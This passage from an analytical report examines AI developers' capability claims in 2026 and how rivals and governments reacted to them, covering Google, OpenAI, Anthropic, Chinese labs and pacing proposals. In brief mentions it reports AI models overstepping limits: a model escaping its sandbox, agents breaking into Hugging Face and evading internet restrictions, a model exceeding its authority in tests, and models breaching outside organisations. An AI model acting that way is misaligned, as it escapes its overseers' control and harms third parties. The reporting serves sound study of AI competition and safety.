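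LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that many AI terms have a broad everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. A speaker can benefit from the first and retreat to the second when challenged, even without intending to deceive. "Hallucination" is one of their examples, and the Astra launch shows the problem. OpenAI's figure of 4.2% apparently measures how often the model misdescribes its own abilities. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. Both tests found a large improvement, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would trust the model's facts far too much.

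"AGI" is even vaguer. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On the day OpenAI welcomed the public to the AGI era, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra had met this definition. Forecasts of AGI are also hard to check because, as Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, promises about an undefined future are almost impossible to verify in the present. This is less true of a forecast that names a year and a specific task, because anyone can eventually check whether it was right.

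Claims of scientific discovery raise similar questions about wording. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. "Helped discover" may be accurate, but it doesn't specify how much of the discovery was Claude's.

### Claims about automating AI research

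The claims that matter most to a rival may be the hardest to check. A developer whose AI can do AI research could improve its models much faster, but only that developer can see how much of its research the AI does.

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A system that needs such help can still be useful, but "automated research intern" suggests more independence than these results do.

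The same month, Anthropic published an index showing that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic cautioned that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The steep rise may also be partly due to how the index is calculated. Suppose Claude's share of the work on a typical project rose steadily from 40% to 60%, and raters said that it led any project where it did more than half the work. The index could then jump from near 0% to near 100%, although Claude's share of the work had grown by only half.

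Companies do not always have a reason to exaggerate automation, since one that admits to a dangerous level of it may have to adopt stricter safeguards. The blog Tech Trenches describes a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6. After follow-up questions, none thought it more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Outsiders cannot repeat such a survey. METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but that is a much higher bar than an intern or a 26% share, so its judgment neither confirms nor contradicts the companies' figures.

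### Chinese claims of parity

Chinese developers often present a new model as the equal of a leading American one. In August 2026, for example, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had unveiled a test model to rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already released Opus 5 in July, so DeepSeek could still be behind even if the claim was true.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every four months, a model that far behind can handle tasks 30% to 50% as long as the best models can. That gap is substantial, but much smaller than talk of a decisive American lead suggests. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, so Chinese models may have been level in mathematics or further behind in office work.

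Broader rankings also show a gap. According to SiliconANGLE, Xiaomi said in September that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index. Astra and Fable 5.1 had led the index with 53 earlier that month. These comparisons cover only released models, so they don't measure what either country's developers had in their laboratories.

### What a rival can find out

A rival developer can test a released model itself instead of relying on the launch post. It can use private tests that cannot have been in the model's training data, and run the model in the same harness as its own models. ARC Prize's most expensive test of Astra cost about $50,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. Developers already do some of this; OpenAI, for example, measured the Claude models' scores on the medical test itself, using its own grading. A rival's engineers also know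 from experience how much a harness or extra computing power can add to a score.

The public has to wait for someone else to do this work and then hear about it. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, so anyone who looked could see the fair comparison, but the unfair one spread more widely.

Even a rival can test only the versions of a model that it can use, and these may be weaker than what the developer has. The public version of Astra refuses to write working attacks, whereas OpenAI obtained its cyber scores with the safeguards switched off. A competitor that bought access would get a lower score and could not tell from that score alone how strong the unrestricted model was. The launch post also briefly gave Sol's score on the newer version of ExploitBench as 11.5% instead of 5.5%, because OpenAI had used a reasoning level that it does not sell.

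When a developer makes a claim about an unreleased model, a rival can compare the claim with its own unreleased work. If the rival's latest training run produced a similar improvement, the claim will seem plausible and may add little to what the rival already expected. If the rival's work has stalled, it cannot easily tell whether the developer has found something new or chosen a test that favors its model.

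## How AI developers have responded to one another's claims

A developer can believe a rival's claim and still change nothing. Good evidence that the claim sped up the developer would have three parts. The first is a dated change of plan soon after the claim, such as an earlier release or a shorter safety review. The second is a memo, recording or testimony that gives the claim as the reason. The third is the absence of a better explanation, such as a product that customers were already using, a loss of users or a delivery of new chips.

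The timing of a release is weak evidence that it was a response to a rival's claim, because AI companies release things so often. If a developer has four main rivals, and each releases something notable every two months on average, at random times, the chance that at least one will do so in the two weeks after any given claim is about 60%, even if none of them heard it. A new model also takes months to build, so a rival that releases one a few days after an announcement must have had it nearly ready. The announcement cannot have led the company to build the model, though it might have brought the release forward or led the company to skip some tests.

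### Google and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later The New York Times reported, citing a memo and a recording, that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several groups to work on AI products. Pichai later suggested that others at Google had used the phrase, not him. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned faster reviews of AI products and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take.

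Google's change of plan can be dated, and there is internal evidence of the reason. But Google was reacting to ChatGPT itself, which a million people had signed up for within five days. OpenAI had claimed little for it, calling it a research preview and warning that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, and its managers had told staff that errors would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google therefore learned less from ChatGPT about what the technology could do than about how many people wanted it despite its mistakes.

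The prospect of a rival's announcement may have led Google to announce its chatbot, Bard, sooner, without necessarily hurrying the product itself. Google unveiled Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, but the public could not use Bard until 21 March. The haste was expensive for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Bard made a factual error in its own advertisement.

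Safety work seems to have suffered too. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that some employees had begged Google not to launch Bard, and that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard wasn't ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority. If Bloomberg's account is right, competition led Google to accept less safety work, as the race models predict, but the competition came from a popular product rather than a public claim about capability.

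### OpenAI's "code red"

Three years later, Google was the challenger. It released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put the model into its app and search engine the same day. About two weeks later, according to The Wall Street Journal and The Information, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff. He moved people onto improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. The Verge had reported that the release was originally planned for later that month.

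The memo is strong evidence that Google changed OpenAI's plans, but again customers could compare two working products. The Gemini app had also grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 came out. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that the code red was not why the model came out that week. Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared.

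It is also unclear how much of this was racing. The memo was about making the chatbot faster and more reliable, and a company can do that without training more dangerous models or testing them less. In January 2025, after DeepSeek published its model R1, Altman had said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but anyone could download R1, so this was also a response to a product.

### Claude Mythos Preview

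Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is closer to a pure claim, because the public could not use the model. Google, however, had access as a launch partner, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its own results that month. OpenAI was not a partner, so it had to rely on what Anthropic and outside testers published.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing flagship model adapted for defensive security work, to vetted users only. The timing suggests that the announcement may have affected the release's date or publicity, but there is no memo or testimony to support a stronger claim. OpenAI had started its scheme for vetted users in February, when it first treated a model as a high cyber risk, and it must have begun adapting the new version before Anthropic's announcement.

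Restricted launches became more common after Anthropic limited access to Mythos. OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month. Anthropic's example may have made it easier for rivals to hold back a model without looking weak. Their models were also becoming capable enough to need such limits. OpenAI had graded Astra under a framework it adopted long before Mythos.

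### Pace, leadership and spending

If claims routinely made rivals hurry, the whole field might speed up. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's data up to September 2026 show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, and about 16 a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026. Progress did not clearly accelerate further in 2026, despite that year's many dramatic announcements.

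The steady trend is weak evidence against an effect of claims. If claims had added three points every year since 2024, the trend would look just as steady, and nobody can observe the same years without claims for comparison. Claims might also have offset a slowdown. A better explanation for the faster progress after April 2024 is that developers were then learning to train models to reason at length before answering.

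The index also covers mostly public models. METR had access to internal ones for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three of the models METR learned about had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos.

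The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might have tuned its models to benchmarks less than other developers did.

METR's explanation for the acceleration does not depend on rivals, because a developer with better tools will go faster even if its competitors say nothing. METR was confident that Anthropic had not been increasing its training computation faster than before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. Rivalry may still have influenced how eagerly Anthropic used AI in its research.

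Anthropic let METR publish the report's main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic apparently worried more about rivals learning its methods than about their learning how fast it was progressing. This is only suggestive, because a company also has commercial reasons to guard its methods.

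The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. That frequency alone does not show that the companies were racing. Three companies that each released a new best model every five months, on fixed and staggered schedules, would produce about 17 changes in that time without reacting to one another.

Spending has risen even more sharply. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of about $410 billion in 2025 and plan about $725 billion for 2026, up 77%, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Some of this spending is competitive. Pichai told investors in 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. But companies also build data centres because customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew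 at an annualised rate of 80 times in early 2026, compared with the 10 times the company had planned for. Most of the four companies also rent computing power to other AI developers, so their spending partly reflects their customers' plans. Separating the effect of capability claims from these other causes would require either a comparison of similar companies that heard different claims or internal documents showing why each board approved the spending.

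### The Astra warning

OpenAI's statement of 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra could have led rivals to speed up or slow down. Meta released an open model on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, both too soon to have resulted from the warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, but it had been updating its models every few months anyway.

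OpenAI did show some restraint alongside the warning. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and on 18 August it announced that it had stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the training slowdown followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI was therefore responding to its own systems rather than to a rival's claims. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning.

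### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down, partly because AI was progressing so quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. His other reason for slowing down was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

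Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not ask them to halt. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to display the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. His claim about capability was therefore also an argument that extra time had become more useful.

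In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, rivals who come to see development as more dangerous have more reason to pace. But Amodei also told his rivals that Anthropic's research was speeding up, which could make them afraid to wait. In the essay, he tried to address that fear with three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, agreed limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

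Rivals' replies were unusually friendly. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports support from Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors and efforts "to make this more than just talk", but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk replied "Dario is right" without committing to anything. Altman disagreed that developers needed an exemption from competition law before they could begin.

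Altman had also reached much of this position before the essay appeared. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's appeal three days earlier. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. A shortage of computing capacity gave OpenAI another reason to consider a pause. Demand for Astra had strained that capacity so much that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of chips loses less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

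Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators is better evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. He made it on the day the essay appeared, and no new product or loss of users explains it. It is among the clearest cases of one developer's words changing another's stated plans, although the promise concerned inspection rather than speed, and OpenAI kept only part of it.

Others opposed the call, including President Trump and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. David Sacks, the technology investor and former White House AI adviser, questioned Amodei's motives.

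### Warnings as marketing

A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also tells investors and customers that the product is powerful. In April, according to TechCrunch, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over its warning about Mythos. Four months later, OpenAI issued a similar warning about Astra.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to go public and telling investors it could eventually compete for $30 trillion in annual revenue. A leader can benefit from rules that keep its rivals behind. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, takes Amodei at his word but notes that some readers saw his essay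 as a ploy ahead of the share sale.

The charge is hard to prove because a sincere executive and a cynical one could both have written the essay. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to discount its account of how fast AI is advancing, but METR's estimate in November broadly supported that account. Anthropic's interest is weaker evidence about whether slowing down would be wise.

### What developers slowed

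Developers slowed some work between August and December. The table combines Heath's report, the companies' own accounts, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

| When (2026) | Developer | What it slowed | Reported or likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run | A model's escape from its sandbox |
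| August | Anthropic | External cyber tests and some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Breaches of outside organisations by its own models |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent's evasion of internet restrictions, and tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority |
| November | Anthropic | The start of its next model's training, by at least six weeks | No specific incident |

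None of these pauses was clearly a reply to a rival's capability claim. The first three followed trouble with the developers' own systems. The fourth is harder to classify because Amodei had given OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for pacing, so a rival's disclosure contributed to the argument behind it. That disclosure was unusually credible, since it embarrassed OpenAI and outside investigators had examined the evidence.

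Amodei announced the fourth pause on 30 November. ABC News reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

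The delay is small compared with the acceleration METR measured. If Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the old rate, they would still make as much progress in a year as the old rate would produce in about 1.7 years, even if the delay had stopped all improvement for six weeks, which it did not.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, 11 days after a stock market debut that had raised $81 billion. Newly listed shares can move sharply for many reasons, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. But if investors reward restraint, announcing a delay is weaker evidence of caution.

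Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. One is a 14-day wait before the company uses a more capable new model to help build its successors, though he wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and planned to add more than 100 others.

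In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The admission is significant because he has watched rivals react for years, but it concerns Anthropic's position as a leader and does not separate the effects of its claims from those of its products. He believes that leading also lets Anthropic spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

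Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but thinks it is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic also leads others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that candidates may praise a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. The only evidence for the effect is Amodei's own recollection.

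Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposed shared standards. The company probably did not conceive the proposal in those hours, and the date was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes a plan for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to raise those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and argued that without shared standards, a developer that slows down on its own cannot know whether others are doing the same.

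OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, even though publishing the figures could help competitors. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit would be, who would verify it and what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

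## How governments have used and answered capability claims

A government can respond to a rival country's capability claim in ways that companies can't, such as banning exports or restricting a model by order. But it may have wanted to do these things already. If its plans are older than the claim, or if people on opposite sides of a policy argument all cite the claim, the claim has probably justified policy more than it has changed it.

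### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, who was then ranked first. Two months later China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

AlphaGo played in public, so Chinese officials could judge its ability without relying on Google's claims. The New York Times reported in July 2017 that two professors who advised the Chinese government thought Lee Sedol's defeat had deeply impressed the country's politicians and helped bring new money into the field. But the State Council had already named AI as a priority in July 2015, eight months before the match. AlphaGo probably made China's plan larger or sped it up, but China would have had an AI policy without it.

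Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to China's 2017 AI plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. But the plan was a list of targets, and the first, to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, amounted to an admission that China was behind.

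The Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, three months before China published its AI plan. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. The Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Chinese plan gave the Pentagon a better argument for a policy it had already begun. It may also have won the Pentagon more money, but how much is unknown.

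### How companies promoted a race with China

Much of the Transformer article's account comes from research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of whom wrote the article. The researchers compared what technology executives said about China with what their companies wanted. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

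*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the effects of arms-race talk, quotes a Senate hearing that May at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both wanted to beat China. At the same hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of earlier Senate hearings, finds that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators then repeated the link.

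This research shows what companies said and who agreed with them, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their vote. Senators may have held these views before the hearings. Responsible Statecraft quotes an observer who infers that the China argument works because lobbyists keep using it, but lobbyists can misjudge whether it works.

Officials also seem to have believed in the race privately. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who found that President Biden's senior officials talked about beating China even more bluntly in private than in public. They would have had little reason to talk that way in private if China had been only a public excuse. The companies could still have helped convince them that the race was real.

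The industry was also divided over policy. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, sees an opportunity to spread American technology. The export controls of October 2022 cost American chipmakers sales, and Transformer attributes them partly to researchers and officials who feared that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. Some of these people worked at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, which the article discloses is also Transformer's main funder. Commercial interest therefore explains the companies' requests for contracts and light regulation better than it explains the chip controls.

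Chinese competition is also real, regardless of who gains from talking about it. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compare China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight layers of the AI economy. They rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. They rate the G7 group as dominant in chips, cloud computing and applications, slightly ahead in communications networks, and level with China in AI models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that a batch of new Chinese models performed within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

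Brookings, by contrast, says American models have a clear lead in overall performance. The gap looks smaller to a customer who needs a cheap, adequate model than to an official worried about the most capable one. Neither view shows that China is racing to build AGI.

### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Anyone could download it, so outsiders could check its performance almost immediately. DeepSeek's claims about cost were harder to check and narrower than many people thought.

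| What DeepSeek reported | How many people understood it | What this left out |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million | China had built a leading AI system for under $6 million | Earlier research, failed experiments, staff and R1's own additional training |
| It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips | China no longer needed advanced American chips | The H800 was a modified version of Nvidia's leading chip, made to comply with the 2022 export controls |
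| R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding | China had caught up | OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier and had already announced o3 |

DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said plainly in its V3 report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. In July 2026, Hindustan Times was still repeating the misreading about chips, describing R1 as proof that China could develop cutting-edge AI without advanced Nvidia chips.

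On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and the cost figure a month earlier, but both drew more attention once its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, just before the fall. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, though cheaper AI could also increase demand for them. The largest technology companies did not cut their spending plans.

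On the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as he had promised during his campaign. The next day he announced Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners said could cost $500 billion. Trump later called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but neither decision can have been a response to the alarm over the model, which came a week after its release.

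People used R1 to argue for opposite policies. OpenAI told the White House in March that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow, and asked for relief from state regulation. Amodei argued that R1 made chip controls more important, because its low cost was roughly in line with falling costs across the industry. The clearest candidate for a policy change in response to R1 is the administration's April restriction on sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China. The government dropped the restriction about three months later, and by August had arranged to take 15% of the revenue from such sales.

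American controls may have encouraged DeepSeek's efficiency. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers responded to restrictions by building models that needed less computing power and by improving their software. If that is right, American officials were partly reacting to a result of their own policy.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

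In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, which it had withheld in April because of the model's hacking abilities. Three days later, according to Hindustan Times, the US government ordered the company to cut off both models for everyone who was not an American citizen. Anthropic could not easily verify its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. The government later relaxed the order and let the company restore Fable from 1 July.

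Anthropic's description of Mythos as dangerous in April was not enough to bring state control. The order came only after the public got Fable and, according to the administration, somebody found a jailbreak, a way to get round the model's safeguards. But a jailbreak is alarming only if the model can do serious harm, and Anthropic had been telling people for two months that Mythos could. Its warnings made the order easier to justify, even if they did not trigger it.

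The jailbreak explanation only partly fits the terms of the order. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, so excluding foreigners makes more sense as a way to keep a valuable capability from other countries. That motive would also depend on officials believing what Anthropic had said about the model.

Some observers instead blamed a quarrel between Anthropic and the Trump administration. In February Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without limits on surveillance and weapons, and Trump had ordered government agencies to stop using its products. Others suspected that the unpopular administration wanted to look tough on AI before the midterm elections. The quarrel explanation fits OpenAI's experience fairly well, since OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger grade for cyber capabilities and still began releasing the model within days.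 However, OpenAI had involved government agencies in testing and had restricted the model's most dangerous abilities, so the two cases differ in more than the companies' relations with Trump.

The available facts don't show which motive mattered most. Advertised capability was probably necessary for the order, because nobody would have restricted a weak model, but it was not sufficient. Other developers could still learn from the episode that a frank warning may be used against them, which would give them a reason to warn less.

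### The Chinese releases of 2026

While Fable was unavailable, Silicon Valley was discussing GLM-5.2, an open model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released the same month. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". That comparison excluded Anthropic's best models, which Washington had just forced off the market. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, claimed only parity with the older Claude Opus 4.8 and hoped to reach Fable's level by early 2027, seven to ten months after Fable came out.

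The Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) describes the other releases. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April. In July, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because American companies had released newer models. An official judging by these rankings would have thought China was closer to the lead in July than in September.

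The American government responded partly by disputing how the Chinese companies got their results. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation is common in the industry, but the agencies alleged that Chinese companies had used unauthorised access to extract capabilities that American developers had restricted. Beijing rejected the charge and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the allegations were still contested.

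The accusation can be true and still help those who make it. American companies can use it to explain a rival's good scores without conceding that the rival is equally skilled, and it supports demands for tighter controls. It also affects investors. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba's shares fell to a 16-month low after Anthropic accused the company of illegally accessing Claude, and one analyst thought the dispute made an American ban on Chinese models more likely.

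### Whether China is racing to AGI

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see no clear sign of that aim in China's public statements or behaviour, and nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that some Chinese companies talk about AGI but that policymakers there are running several other AI races, including one to make models more efficient. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

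Spending plans offer some evidence that Chinese companies didn't want to race. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years. That is less than a tenth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 alone. But the evidence is weak, because Chinese companies also had less capital and fewer chips to buy.

Chinese officials' statements are less reassuring. A top official called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in September (Mint, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". In July, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, but in the same speech he criticised countries that put their own security above others'.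 These statements describe a country determined to catch up and unwilling to slow down, but they don't mention a plan to reach AGI first.

Z.ai and other companies are more explicit and say that AGI is their goal. In July Tang told his staff that Z.ai would work for two years on AI that can improve itself, and would spend billions of dollars on safety and on understanding how AI makes decisions. Companies that the Chinese government supports may be racing to AGI even if the government itself is not.

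The best example of a claim that changed a government's behaviour also comes from Mint, which reports that Beijing reacted with alarm to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.ai said it had matched Mythos. Mythos was not on public sale, so Chinese officials had to rely mainly on what Anthropic, its partners and outside testers said about it. China was already trying to catch up, and Mint does not give the officials' orders or name the companies they pressed. Still, matching a particular hacking ability is a more specific goal than catching up in general, and Mythos is the obvious reason for choosing it.

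Trade in chips is evidence against an all-out race on either side. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States repeatedly relaxed its controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 with conditions. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that thought the next two years would decide everything would probably buy all the chips it could get. China's small orders fit a longer contest in which it wants to stop depending on the United States.

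Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is. A review by He and Heeks of writing on an "AI cold war" found critics making a similar argument about military AI. If so, American lobbying could provoke Beijing much as the extremist does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. The evidence for this is limited so far, because Beijing has also had chip controls and actual American models to react to.

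### How large a lead is large enough

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he added that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. If American developers were six months ahead and then advanced at half the speed of Chinese ones, China would catch up after 12 months. A complete halt of six weeks by every American developer would use up almost a quarter of the lead.

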